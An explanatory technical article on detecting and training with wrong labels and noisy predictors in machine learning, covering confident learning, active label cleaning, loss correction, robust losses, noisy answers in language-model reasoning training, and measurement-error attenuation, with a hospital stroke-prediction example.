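Northcutt and colleagues flipped 20% of the training labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Confident learning found 86% of the wrong labels, but a third of the labels it flagged were correct. Dropping all the flagged cases still raised accuracy on clean test labels from 78% to 91%. With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy rose from 60% to 87%, but with 70% flipped, it rose only from 27% to 32%.

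The gains were smaller when the label errors had not been added on purpose. MIT's course lecture *Label Errors and Confident Learning* puts the number of label issues in ImageNet, a photograph collection, at more than 100,000. When Northcutt and colleagues had people check 500 flagged images, 58% had a problem, such as a wrong label, two objects in one picture, or overlapping classes like "tub" and "bathtub". Removing flagged images improved accuracy only moderately.

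### Other signs of a wrong label

A simpler method sorts cases by their loss, which is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the recorded label. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2020) prove in *Error-Bounded Correction of Noisy Labels* that a low probability from a classifier trained on noisy labels can be good evidence that a label is wrong.

Ranking texts by loss works very well when the model is strong enough. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, took language models already trained on large amounts of text, trained them further on the noisy labels, and ranked held-out texts by loss. On three sets of real errors, this beat earlier models by 9 to 36 percentage points on the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when a detector finds most of the errors without flagging many correct labels.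 In their test on tweets, adding confident learning helped little or not at all.

The model's scores during training can also help identify wrong labels. The area under the margin is the gap between the model's score for the recorded label and its highest score for any other label, averaged over training. A wrong label tends to have a small or negative margin, because similar cases with correct labels raise the model's score for the true class. To choose a cut-off, users of the method assign some cases to an invented extra class and measure the margins of these deliberately wrong labels.

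Other detectors compare a case's label with those of its nearest neighbours. In *An Adaptive Data-Cleaning Framework for Noisy-Label Detection*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) set the number of neighbours to the square root of the number of cases with the same recorded label. Each of 2,500 images recorded as donkeys would have 50 neighbours. If 45 of an image's neighbours had other labels, its disagreement would be 0.9. Neighbours are less useful near the boundary between two classes, where similar cases can correctly have different labels. Fang and colleagues point out that loss-based scores have a related problem, because an ambiguous case with a correct label can score as badly as a mislabelled one.

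To find wrong labels, Jakubik and colleagues try to measure a model's confidence more accurately. A neural network can give a class a high probability even when a small change would lead it to predict something else. They switch off random parts of the network, repeat the prediction many times, and use the average probabilities and their spread to decide which labels are suspect. On four image datasets, these methods found wrong labels better than standard confident learning.

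### How well detection works

In *An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification in remote sensing*, Kröber, Hoxha and Roscher (2026) used two sets of land-use images to compare three detectors of wrong labels: confident learning, the area under the margin, and TopoFilter, which links neighbouring images and keeps the largest connected group in each class. They corrupted 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the training labels and left the test labels clean. The errors were either uniform, spread unevenly over many classes, or concentrated in a few pairs of classes.

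Precision (the share of flagged labels that were wrong) and recall (the share of wrong labels that the detector flagged) ranged from about 0.4 to 1. Cleaning left at most 1.8% of labels wrong at 10% noise and at most 11.3% at 30% noise. TopoFilter most often had the best precision and recall. Confident learning had the lowest recall in 23 of 24 settings, but it gave the best estimate of the total amount of noise in about half of them.

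Accuracy on the clean test labels improved by these amounts, averaged over detectors, noise types and datasets:

| Training labels corrupted | Average gain from cleaning |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 2.6 points |
| 30% | 11.2 points |
| 50% | 15.5 points |
| 70% | 4.1 points |

At 10% noise, the wrong labels had lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, and cleaning recovered most of that loss. At 70% concentrated noise, cleaning no longer reduced the share of wrong labels, and accuracy usually fell. When so many errors go to the same wrong class, that class can become more common than the right one. With 70% noise of the other types, TopoFilter and the margin method found most of the wrong labels but also flagged so many correct ones that less than a tenth of the training set sometimes remained.

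Kröber and colleagues did not test instance-dependent noise, the kind most likely to matter in a hospital. Fang and colleagues reported high recall, but they tested only symmetric noise, which is the easiest case.

### Correct or remove?

Removing a case with a suspect label discards data that may have been fine, while correcting the label keeps the case but can replace a right label with a wrong one. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Which Is More Effective in Label Noise Cleaning, Correction or Filtering?*, compare the two methods using a bound on the final model's error. Their theory favours correction when both methods would leave about the same share of wrong labels, in which case correction also leaves a larger dataset.

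For individual cases, they recommend correcting labels that are very likely to be wrong and removing cases whose labels have a medium probability of being wrong. In the example above, the hospital would change D to "no stroke" and drop J. They add that if a setting such as the cut-off for suspicion is poorly chosen, removing cases may do less harm than correcting labels.

Automatic correction can also reinforce a model's mistakes, because the model trains on the labels it has changed and then gives the wrong ones an even higher probability. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this by waiting until training has settled and then gradually blending the model's predictions with the recorded labels. On six datasets, this method lowered the error rate of the labels by only about a quarter on average, though that was better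 than the other correction methods tested. *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (Lin, Liu and Zhou, 2026) uses a small set of clean labels to keep such errors from growing.

### Active label cleaning

If people do the correcting, their time is the main cost. Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, rank cases so that a fixed number of new labels corrects as many wrong ones as possible. For a case with a single recorded label, their score is

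−log p(recorded label) − H(p)

The first term is the loss, which is high when the label is probably wrong. H(p) is the entropy of the model's predictions, which is high when the model spreads its probability over several classes, as it tends to do for images that people also find hard.

Suppose two images are both labelled "donkey", and the model gives "donkey" a probability of 5% for each, so both have a loss of 3.0. For the first image, the remaining 95% goes to "horse", so the entropy is 0.2 and the score is 2.8. For the second, the 95% is split evenly among three other animals, so the entropy is 1.2 and the score is about 1.8. The annotators review the first image before the second because its score is higher.

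New annotators then label the image until one label has more votes than any other. One new vote is enough to confirm the old label, but overturning it takes at least two because the first dissenting vote only produces a tie. Ambiguous images can take many more votes, so the score puts them later. The model can also be updated with the corrected labels before the next round.

Bernhardt and colleagues simulated this process on everyday photographs, using the votes of about 50 real annotators per image, and on 26,684 chest X-rays. Initially, 85% of the photograph labels and 87% of the X-ray labels were correct. Choosing images by an ordinary network's ranking, rather than at random, reached 90% with 2.5 times fewer new labels on the photographs and 3 times fewer on the X-rays. With better models, the saving was up to fourfold. The difficulty term made little difference on the X-rays, and the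 researchers left it out there.

Cleaning also improved the models trained on the labels. An ordinary network trained on 5,000 photographs, 30% of them wrongly labelled, was 64.1% accurate. After annotators relabelled about a third of the images, its accuracy rose to between 68.4% and 70.9%, depending on which model was used to rank the images. A network trained on clean labels reached 73.6%.

Errors in the test labels can also make the worse of two models look better. With 40% instance-dependent noise in the test labels, a model with a true accuracy of 65.8% scored 46.5%, while one with a true accuracy of 69.9% scored 45.9%. Relabelling a tenth of the test images put the two in the right order, but by less than 0.1 points. Relabelling a fifth widened the gap to 0.6 points. Bernhardt and colleagues recommend cleaning the test labels to an acceptable level before working on the training labels.

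### Errors that fit the pattern

All these detectors learn from the labels they check. They flag labels that disagree with the general pattern, so if the pattern is wrong, they can flag the correct labels instead.

The Abu Dhabi label leaves out the codes for brain haemorrhage. Suppose 100 patients had a haemorrhage, and 10 of them also have a listed stroke code. If "stroke" includes haemorrhages, 90 labels are wrong and 10 are right. A model trained on these labels would give such patients a stroke probability of about 10%. The 90 wrong labels would then look normal, while the 10 correct ones would count as errors under the thresholds in the earlier example, since their 90% probability of "no stroke" is above 0.82. Automatic correction would change those 10 to "no stroke", making all 100 labels wrong.

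A better detector would not solve this, for the same reason that no algorithm could tell apart the two hospitals with identical records in Im and Grigas's example. Detection works when wrong labels are a minority among similar cases. If coders miss 40% of strokes in one group of patients, a model given detailed discharge letters may still find many of the missed strokes, because most strokes in that group are labelled correctly.

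Human errors often follow patterns that a model can learn. Chong and colleagues took tweets in which experts had labelled each word's part of speech, and replaced some of the labels with real annotators' mistakes. A model's losses on these wrong labels overlapped heavily with its losses on correct ones, whereas its losses on randomly flipped labels stood out. Models stayed accurate as random errors increased, but their true accuracy fell steadily as human errors increased. With the more realistic kinds of human error, accuracy seemed to rise when it was measured on equally noisy test labels.

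*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* also found that the errors confident learning flagged in CIFAR-10 did not match those people recognised. Bernhardt and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss consistent errors. They also note that picking cases at random can work better than ranking them with a model if most of the labels are wrong.

### What independent information adds

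To find a consistent error, the hospital needs information that does not share the error's cause. A panel of radiologists provided this for the chest X-rays by looking at the images themselves, whereas software had taken the original labels from written reports. In Bernhardt and colleagues' set, the software had labelled 808 images as pneumonia, but the panel saw signs of pneumonia in only 367 of them. The panel also saw signs of pneumonia in 556 of the 6,669 images labelled "no finding".

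Finding false stroke codes by chart review takes much less work than finding missed strokes. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, about 61 have a recorded stroke, and 49 of those records are false. Careful reviewers could remove the false records by reading only those 61 charts. The model would then learn a risk of 0.82p instead of 0.77p + 0.05, so it would no longer predict a 5% risk for patients who have none.

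Missed strokes are harder to find because only two or three of the roughly 939 patients with no recorded stroke had one. Reviewers choosing charts at random would have to read about 370 to find one. A detector can shorten the search, but the hospital should still review some charts the detector did not flag, to learn what kinds of error it misses.

A chart review can't find a stroke that was never recorded in the chart. For the woman who had her stroke abroad, the hospital would need an insurance claim, a phone call or another hospital's records.

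A second instrument can also reveal wrong labels. In *Help the machine to help you*, Bontempelli, Busso and colleagues (2025) asked students every half hour where they were, while an app collected data from their phones. A model trained on each student's answers flagged suspicious ones, and in the evening the app asked the student to confirm or correct them. Asking again can catch a careless answer. But a student who gives the same false answer every time may repeat it, and the model may not flag it because it was trained on those answers. The phone's GPS position can expose such an answer because it does not depend on what the student reported, although students can switch GPS off.

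### When experts disagree

Human reviewers do not always reach a clear answer. Chong and colleagues had five people read each of 1,310 film reviews whose positive or negative labels confident learning had flagged as possible errors. A majority upheld the original label for 769 reviews and agreed on a different one for 183. No label won a majority for the remaining 358.

Some of that disagreement came from careless workers. In an earlier check of the same reviews, with looser controls on the workers, 552 reviews had no majority label. Chong and colleagues found that some workers had spent unreasonably little time on the texts, and stricter rules reduced the number of reviews without a majority by about a third. The rest may include reviews that are mixed, such as one that praises the acting but criticizes the ending.

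A majority can also be wrong. In the tweets, the majority vote of ordinary annotators differed from the experts' label for about 20% of words. More votes from the same kind of annotator reduce random mistakes, but they don't correct a misunderstanding that most of the annotators share.

Experts can disagree about whether a patient had a stroke because the definition is vague or because the evidence is unclear. If two neurologists disagree about whether a transient ischaemic attack counts, the hospital can define the outcome more precisely. A new definition won't help if the scan is unclear, and forcing a yes or no would make the label look more certain than the evidence. The hospital can instead train the model on the share of experts who diagnosed a stroke, so the label is 0.6 if three of five did.

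## How can a model be trained well on labels that stay wrong?

A hospital that cannot check every chart has to train on some wrong labels. Under the worst-case theory above, a method can do little better than ignore the noise. Methods that do better need either an assumption about how the labels went wrong or information from another source.

### Correcting the loss

Loss correction uses the transition matrix T of flipping probabilities. If coders miss 40% of strokes and never record a false one, T is

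| | Recorded no stroke | Recorded stroke |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truly no stroke | 1 | 0 |
| Truly stroke | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Ordinary training would then lead the model to predict 42% for patients with a true risk of 70%.

Forward correction adds the noise to the model's predictions before comparing them with the labels. If q is the model's vector of class probabilities, the loss is

−log (Tᵀq)_Y'

Here that means comparing 0.6 times the predicted risk with the recorded labels. The best fit is a predicted risk of 70%, because 0.6 × 70% = 42%. Once training ends, the hospital drops the matrix and uses the predicted risk directly.

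Backward correction changes the loss instead, by multiplying the vector of losses for each possible label by the inverse of T. Write ℓ₁ for the ordinary loss when the label is "stroke" and ℓ₀ for the loss when it is "no stroke". In this example, a recorded "no stroke" keeps its loss of ℓ₀, and a recorded stroke gets

(ℓ₁ − 0.4ℓ₀) / 0.6

Suppose ten similar patients had strokes and coders recorded six. The six contribute 10ℓ₁ − 4ℓ₀, and the four missed strokes contribute 4ℓ₀. The total is 10ℓ₁, the same as if all ten labels were right.

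As the predicted risk for a recorded stroke approaches 100%, ℓ₀ grows without limit, and subtracting it makes the corrected loss fall without limit. A network that can memorise its training cases can keep lowering this loss just by becoming more certain about the recorded strokes. With two classes, the divisor 1 − a − b shrinks as the labels become less informative, so chance variation also grows.

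Both corrections need T, which can be estimated by confident learning or from a small set of checked labels. A third method is to find cases whose true class is certain. Among patients who definitely had strokes, for example, the share with a recorded stroke estimates 1 − a.

Discharge letters may include patients who certainly had a stroke, but in a 12-month forecast no patient is certain to have one. Suppose the highest true risk in any group is 70%, which appears in the records as 42%. If the hospital assumes that everyone in that group will have a stroke, it will conclude that coders miss 58% of strokes, and it will overestimate every risk by a factor of 1/0.7. The same records would also fit a hospital where coders miss nothing and the highest true risk is 42%. Without further information, T is not identifiable, which means that several different matrices fit the data equally well.

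Researchers often test these methods on CIFAR-N, which adds labels from human annotators to two sets of small photographs. CIFAR-10N has ten classes and several sets of labels. CIFAR-100N has 100 classes, and about 40% of its training labels are wrong. On CIFAR-100N, *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) reports accuracies of 55.5% for ordinary training and 57.0% for forward correction. VolMinNet, which learns T along with the classifier, reached 57.8%. The small gains make sense, because people's mistakes depend on the particular picture and no single matrix describes them.

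### Limiting the pull of a wrong label

Ordinary training minimizes cross-entropy, −log u, where u is the probability the model gives to the recorded label. When u is small, training pushes hard to raise it. This helps if the label is right and the case is difficult, but hurts if the label is wrong.

Mean absolute error, which is 1 − u up to a constant factor, pushes much less in such cases. Generalised cross-entropy, (1 − u^r)/r, lies between cross-entropy and mean absolute error. The table gives the size of each loss's push on the model's score for the recorded class, using r = 0.7 for generalised cross-entropy.

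| Probability of recorded label | Cross-entropy | Generalised cross-entropy | Mean absolute error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Mean absolute error is also symmetric. Hu and Ma (2026), in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, define a symmetric loss as one whose values for all the possible labels add up to the same constant C, whatever the model predicts. With K classes and symmetric noise at rate τ, the average loss of a case is then

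(1 − τ)L + (τ/(K − 1))(C − L) = (1 − τK/(K − 1))L + a constant

where L is the loss for the true label. With ten classes and 40% noise, the factor in front of L is 0.56. The noise shrinks the differences between good and bad predictions but doesn't change which prediction is best.

The drawback is that an unusual donkey with the right label has as little effect on training as a horse labelled "donkey". Training with mean absolute error can also start slowly. With 100 classes, an untrained model gives every label a probability of about 1%, so the gradient from mean absolute error is about a hundredth the size of the gradient from cross-entropy. When Zhu and colleagues trained on entirely correct CIFAR-100 labels, mean absolute error reached 90.7% accuracy and cross-entropy 92.9%.

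Newer losses are designed to keep the robustness without this drawback. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* proposes a loss called ANTIDOTE, which reached 62.2% test accuracy on CIFAR-100N. Generalised cross-entropy reached 56.7%, only about a point above ordinary training. These figures are each method's highest test accuracy at any point during training, so they don't show any later decline.

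That decline can be substantial. Hu and Ma show that models trained on noisy CIFAR-100 labels with two established robust losses improve quickly and then stall or get worse. A small gradient on wrong labels delays memorisation without preventing it, and the gradient of mean absolute error grows as the model's probability for a wrong label rises towards 50%. Hu and Ma combine a term that treats the classes separately with one that compares the recorded class with each alternative in turn, and the combination did better than either term alone on CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N.

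### Selecting cases early in training

Neural networks tend to learn patterns that many cases share before they memorise individual exceptions. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained an image network on the noisiest labels in CIFAR-10N, 39.4% of which were wrong in the sample they checked. After two passes through the data, the network's predictions differed from 39.5% of the labels. After 40 passes, they differed from 0.6%, because the network had memorised nearly all the wrong labels.

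Memorising wrong labels lowered accuracy in a test reported in *SelectMix* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025). With 40% of CIFAR-10 labels flipped symmetrically, an ordinary network's accuracy peaked at 83.0% but averaged only 64.9% over the last ten passes through the training data.

Sample selection uses the early period of training, when a large loss still suggests a wrong label. In Co-teaching, two networks train side by side, and each picks the cases with the smallest losses for the other to learn from. This makes it harder for a network to reinforce its own mistakes. DivideMix fits two overlapping bell curves to the losses, one for labels that are probably right and one for labels that are probably wrong. It then drops the suspect labels but keeps the images, and trains on the networks' own predictions for them. This is a form of semi-supervised learning, which combines labelled and unlabelled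 cases.

Selecting training cases by their loss can discard rare cases whose labels are correct, as confident learning can on a 12-month forecast. Suppose 14 of 1,000 patients have a stroke and every label is right. A model that has learned little more than the average risk predicts a risk of about 1.4% for everyone, so each stroke has a loss of 4.3 and each other case a loss of 0.01. A rule that discards the 5% of cases with the largest losses would discard all 14 patients who had a stroke.

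Selection also works poorly when classes look alike. In *Learning What to Trust in Multimodal Learning under Noisy Supervision*, Zou and Xia (2026) analyse a method that scores each case by how well it lines up with the main direction of its recorded class. They assume two classes, noise that depends only on the true class, and a majority of correct labels. If 20% of the labels in a class are wrong, their formula gives an average score gap between correctly and wrongly labelled cases of 1 when the two class directions are perpendicular, but only 0.16 when they are 30 degrees apart.

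People often confuse these classes. In CIFAR-100N, 35% of the wrong labels name a class from the same broad group as the right one. A detector that Li and colleagues built to work even after memorisation found 28% of these errors but 54% of the others. *Holistic Reliability Propagation* (2026) also reports that several methods that do well on artificial noise did worse on Animal-10N, a set of animal photographs with real annotation errors.

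### Ignoring the noise, with better features

In 2024, a much simpler method scored highest on most of the CIFAR-N benchmark. Zhu and colleagues took features from DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, and fitted a linear classifier to the noisy labels as if they were correct. The table compares this method with ProMix, the strongest specialised method in their comparison, and with the same linear classifier on features learned only from unlabelled CIFAR images.

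| Training labels | Share wrong | Linear, DINOv2 features | ProMix | Linear, CIFAR-only features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10N, combined votes | 9% | 98.7% | 97.7% | 91.8% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst labels | 40% | 95.7% | 96.3% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-100N | 40% | 83.2% | 73.8% | 58.0% |

The last column suggests that the lead came from the features, which DINOv2 had learned from a huge outside collection of images. Without those features, ignoring the noise did much worse than ProMix. Learning features without labels can still help when no outside data is available. *Pre-train to Gain* (2025) found that doing so on the same training images, before training with labels, improved ordinary networks on both CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N.

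The features have to stay fixed. When Zhu and colleagues went on to train a whole network, a smaller version of DINOv2, on the worst CIFAR-10N labels, its accuracy fell from 91.1% to 67.4%. With correct labels, training the whole network raised accuracy from 96.1% to 98.2%. Label noise can still lower a classifier's accuracy when the features are good. With artificial noise that depended on the image, the linear classifier's accuracy fell from 99.1% at 10% noise to 93.4% at 40% and 74.7% at 50%.

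Robust losses helped little with DINOv2 features. The best gained about one point on the worst CIFAR-10N labels, and none beat cross-entropy on CIFAR-100N.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Margin Risk Minimization*, got somewhat better results from the same classifier. Their method calculates each case's margin, which is the predicted probability of the recorded label minus that of the most likely other label. In each training batch, it sets a threshold so that a chosen share of the margins, between 5% and 25%, falls below it. It then adds a term to the loss that rewards larger margins, mostly for cases above the threshold. Cases below the threshold stay in the ordinary loss, so the method gives more emphasis to high-margin cases without discarding the rest.

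This raised accuracy to 97.2% on the worst CIFAR-10N labels, above ProMix, and to 84.0% on CIFAR-100N. Both scores beat every result in the 2024 comparison. The same linear classifier trained on correct labels reached 99.3% and 92.9%, so the new term recovered 1.5 of the 3.5 points lost to noise on CIFAR-10N, but only 0.8 of the 9.7 points lost on CIFAR-100N.

The gains were similar for ordinary networks. With 20% artificial noise, the method added 1.6 points on average across three image datasets and four losses. On a census table with 20% of the labels flipped, it raised the AUROC of a small network trained with the standard loss from 0.784 to 0.852. On CIFAR-100, more than 78% of the cases it gave little weight were mislabelled, so fewer than 22% had correct labels.

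Shi and colleagues say their guarantee holds under arbitrary noise, but it includes a term for the distance between the noisy and true label distributions. More data does not shrink that term, so the guarantee is very weak if the noise is bad enough.

A hospital's table of diagnosis codes has no equivalent of DINOv2, and the closest substitute is a pretrained model for tables, such as TabPFN.

### Models that learn to reason from wrong answers

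Language models trained to solve mathematics problems also learn from labels, which are the recorded answers to the problems. The model attempts each problem several times, a program compares its final answers with the recorded one, and training makes the matching attempts more likely. A wrong recorded answer therefore directly harms training only if the model sometimes gives that answer. If it never does, no attempt matches and the model learns nothing from the problem.

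Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, trained a four-billion-parameter model on 800 problems after making between 10% and 90% of the recorded answers wrong. The wrong answers were strings the model was unlikely to produce in one version of the experiment, and the model's own mistakes in the other.

They also tried relabelling during training. After an initial period, their method replaces a recorded answer with the model's most common answer if that answer has become more frequent and was also the most common one earlier. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks. The untrained model averaged 24.8.

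| Answers wrong | Answers the model never gives | Same, with relabelling | The model's own mistakes | Same, with relabelling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

When half the training answers were wrong, relabelling recovered most of the lost performance. The model had learned enough from the correctly labelled problems to solve many of the others, and more than 90% of the answers the method chose were right. When 90% of the training answers were wrong and the errors were the model's own mistakes, training left the model worse than before, and relabelling only brought it back to about where it had started.

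When half the answers were replaced by the model's own mistakes, small-loss selection cut the score from 35.5 to 18.1. In this kind of training, a small loss often means that the attempts were all correct or all incorrect. The model learns nothing from such a problem, and the small loss isn't evidence that the recorded answer is correct.

Earlier studies had suggested that such models could learn almost as well from entirely wrong answers as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked one of the datasets behind this claim and found that at least 16% of its "wrong" answers were right. After they removed these, models trained on wrong answers scored 8 to 10 points lower than models trained on correct ones, and no higher than models rewarded only for putting their answers in the required format. Part of the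 improvement over the untrained model in Yang and colleagues' table may therefore have little to do with mathematics.

Zhu and Kang also tested human errors. They corrected 600 examples from a dataset that pairs questions with database queries and found that 372 of the recorded queries were wrong. Models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. A version of forward correction did not reliably help. It had also failed on the mathematics problems with half the answers wrong, even though Zhu and Kang gave it the true noise rates. Forward correction assumes that errors occur at random, but the human errors depended on the question.

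Random errors do far less damage. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model to write code and sometimes reversed the results of all the tests for a problem, choosing at random again each time the problem came up. Error rates of up to 20% lowered performance by less than one point on average, and a rate of 30% lowered it by about two, although the true losses could be larger because there were only 90 validation problems. At error rates of 40% and above, performance dropped substantially.

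If p is the chance of a reversal, the average update is 1 − 2p times the clean one, apart from some technical adjustments. When p is 30%, the model still moves in the right direction on average, at 40% of the strength. A wrong answer in a dataset does not average out this way, because it stays the same every time the model is trained on that problem.

### When the assumptions are false

Loss correction assumes that the hospital knows T and that the same T applies to everyone. Suppose again that doctors miss 40% of strokes in Black patients and 20% in others, and the hospital corrects for a 30% miss rate in all patients. A Black patient with a true risk of 12% then gets a corrected risk of 10.3%, while another patient with a true risk of 10% gets 11.4%. The average risk may look right, but the Black patient is still ranked below a patient whose true risk is lower.

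Robust losses need the right label to be the most common one among similar cases. The theory that Hu and Ma use also assumes that the features settle the true class. That is reasonable for most photographs, but not for a 12-month forecast. For a patient with a true stroke risk of 10%, predicting a risk of q gives an average absolute error of

0.1(1 − q) + 0.9q = 0.1 + 0.8q

The expected loss is lowest at q = 0 when the true risk is below 50%, so a flexible model trained with this loss would predict no risk for everyone below that threshold, even if every label were right. Generalised cross-entropy with r = 0.7 would preserve the ranking of risks but predict less than 0.1% for a true risk of 10%. A loss that does well on image benchmarks can therefore make a model's predicted risks badly wrong.

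Sample selection relies on correct labels fitting the pattern the network learns first. When most labels in a group are wrong, as in the earlier example of brain haemorrhages, sample selection discards the correct ones. Relabelling during training has the same weakness. Yang and colleagues assume that the model is initially more likely to give the right answer than the wrong recorded one, and that learning from correctly labelled problems helps with the mislabelled ones.

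A linear classifier on fixed features can be trained well on wrong labels only if the features separate the classes and, wherever a class is truly the most likely, it is also the most common label. This approach does not correct the predicted probabilities for the label errors.

The hospital cannot confirm any of these assumptions from the recorded labels alone, so it has to check some charts. To estimate, within about ten percentage points, the share of strokes that coders miss, it needs around 100 true strokes from each patient group it wants to compare. At 14 strokes per 1,000 patients, reviewers picking charts at random would have to read about 7,000 per group. They could read fewer by sampling more heavily from the charts a detector flags, as long as they weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

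## What do errors in the predictors cost?

Even if the hospital has corrected every label, its model still learns from recorded predictors W that differ from the true values X. These errors bias estimates of how strongly each predictor is related to the outcome, and they leave the model with less information about each patient. Statisticians have written far more about the bias, but the lost information usually matters more for prediction.

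### How random error flattens a slope

Take one predictor with random error, W = X + U, and suppose the outcome rises by β on average for each unit of X. Least squares, the standard way to fit a straight line, gives a slope equal to the covariance of W and Y divided by the variance of W. The error doesn't change the covariance, because U is unrelated to Y. But it raises the variance from Var(X) to Var(X) + Var(U), so the slope becomes

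β × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(U)) = βr

Here r is the reliability, the share of the recorded predictor's variance that comes from the true value. Statisticians call this flattening attenuation.

Suppose patients' usual blood pressures have a standard deviation of 15 mmHg, and single readings vary around each patient's usual pressure with a standard deviation of 10 mmHg. The reliability is 225/325, or 0.69, so the fitted slope is 69% of the true one. More patients would only make the estimate of that flattened slope more precise. Random error in a numerical outcome scatters the points above and below the line without flattening it.

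### Why the flattened slope predicts best

Suppose Y = X, the average of X is zero, and X and U both have a variance of 1. The reliability is 0.5, so the fitted slope on W is 0.5. If a model predicts bW for some slope b, its error is (1 − b)X − bU, and its mean squared error is

(1 − b)² + b²

The first term is the error from shrinking the true value, and the second is the error from passing measurement error on to the prediction. Their sum is lowest at b = 0.5, where it equals 0.5. A "corrected" slope of 1 describes the relation between X and Y perfectly, but applying it to W gives an error of 1, the same as ignoring W and predicting the average for everyone.

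For example, some patients have a reading of 2 because their true value is high, and others because the error happened to be large. If the true values and the errors have equal variances, each contributes half of the reading on average, so patients with a reading of 2 have an average true value of 1. The flattened slope predicts 1 for them, while the corrected slope predicts 2.

If staff measure W in the same way for the training data and for new patients, the best prediction from W needs no correction. Spicker, Nazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges for Predictive Modeling With Neural Network Techniques*, trace this argument to a textbook by Carroll and colleagues. In their summary, W is an error-free measurement of itself, and a model can learn directly how Y depends on it. A steady systematic error, such as a cuff that always reads 5 mmHg too high, needs no correction either, because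 the fitted line shifts by the same amount. This no longer holds if the hospital replaces the cuff after training.

Kukush and Senko (2020), in *Prediction in polynomial errors-in-variables models*, prove a version of this result for models with several predictors. If the true values and errors of the badly measured predictors follow normal distributions, predictions from ordinary least squares on the recorded values approach the best possible predictions as the data grows. The same is true of polynomial models with one badly measured predictor, provided they include all the lower powers. They warn that a quadratic model without a linear term can predict very badly.

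They also give an example where substituting W for X fails. Suppose Y = |X|, so that high and low values are equally bad, and the variances are again 1. Patients with a reading of 0 have true values on both sides of 0, so their average outcome is 0.56 rather than 0. The best curve for predicting Y from W is therefore rounded at the bottom. A model that can only fit a V touching zero cannot fit this curve, but a more flexible model can learn it from W and Y without any correction for measurement error.

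With several predictors, an error in one can also bias the slopes of the others. *MEBoost* (Brown, Weaver and Wolfson, 2017) notes that slopes can then grow, shrink or change sign. Suppose Y still equals X, where X is now true blood pressure on a standardised scale. The model also includes the patient's exact age, which has a correlation of 0.5 with X. Least squares gives the blood-pressure reading a slope of 0.43 and age a slope of 0.29, even though age has no effect of its own. This would mislead a researcher studying causes. But including age improves prediction, reducing the mean squared error from 0.50 to 0.43, because age provides information about true blood pressure. The advice to use many imperfect predictors together relies on the same effect.

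### What clean labels and flexible models cannot recover

In the one-predictor example, an error of 0.5 remained even with perfect labels and the best possible slope. Any model has to give the same prediction to all patients with the same W, but those patients' outcomes have a variance of 0.5.

The same thing happens with diagnosis codes. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 patients have diabetes and a 3% risk of stroke, and the other 8,000 have a 1% risk. The hospital has a diabetes code for 1,700 of the 2,000. Among the 8,300 patients without a code, 89 will have a stroke, so a model trained on perfect stroke labels predicts a risk of 1.07% for each of them. That prediction is correct on average, but the 300 patients with unrecorded diabetes have nearly three times that risk. Rereading charts to correct the stroke labels would not change their predictions.

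Checking calibration would not reveal the problem. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, simulated patients whose risk depended on one predictor, and used equally noisy measurements to train and test the model. The calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are neither too extreme nor too close to the average, stayed at 1 however large the error was. The AUROC fell as the error grew. It was about 0.80 with perfect measurement, and the published averages imply about 0.76 at a reliability of 0.8, 0.71 at 0.5 and 0.63 at 0.2.

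Flexible models can learn a curve whose shape isn't known in advance, but they can't overcome the limit that errors in the predictors place on accuracy. In one of Spicker and colleagues' simulations, a neural network did much better than linear regression when both received the true predictors, because the outcome depended on them in a complicated way. When both received noisy measurements instead, they did about equally well.

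Noisy predictors also make overfitting worse. A large network can still fit its training data closely, but the lowest error it can reach on new cases rises. Spicker and colleagues predicted the diastolic blood pressure of 10,554 American adults from their age, sex, health and reported sodium and potassium intake. Most people reported their diet on two days. The table shows the mean squared error of four of the models.

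| Model | Training data | New cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network, diet reports entered separately | 126.6 | 142.9 |
| Network, average of the reports | 128.3 | 142.1 |
| Simple linear regression, average of the reports | 138.7 | 146.9 |
| Regression with selected interactions | 132.3 | 142.1 |

The network with separate reports fitted the training data best but did slightly worse on new cases than the network with averages. Neither network beat the regression with selected interactions.

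Better measurement lowers the limit. In the example with variances of 1, averaging k independent readings per patient reduces the lowest possible error to 1/(1 + k), which is 0.33 for two readings and 0.20 for four. Adding patients brings a model closer to its limit but doesn't lower the limit. Spicker and colleagues simulated studies with a fixed total number of diet reports. With 60,000 or 120,000 reports, a network predicted better when fewer people each reported on more days. With 12,000 reports this pattern disappeared, apparently because the network had too few people to learn from. A hospital that trains on the average of four readings also has to take four readings from each new patient.

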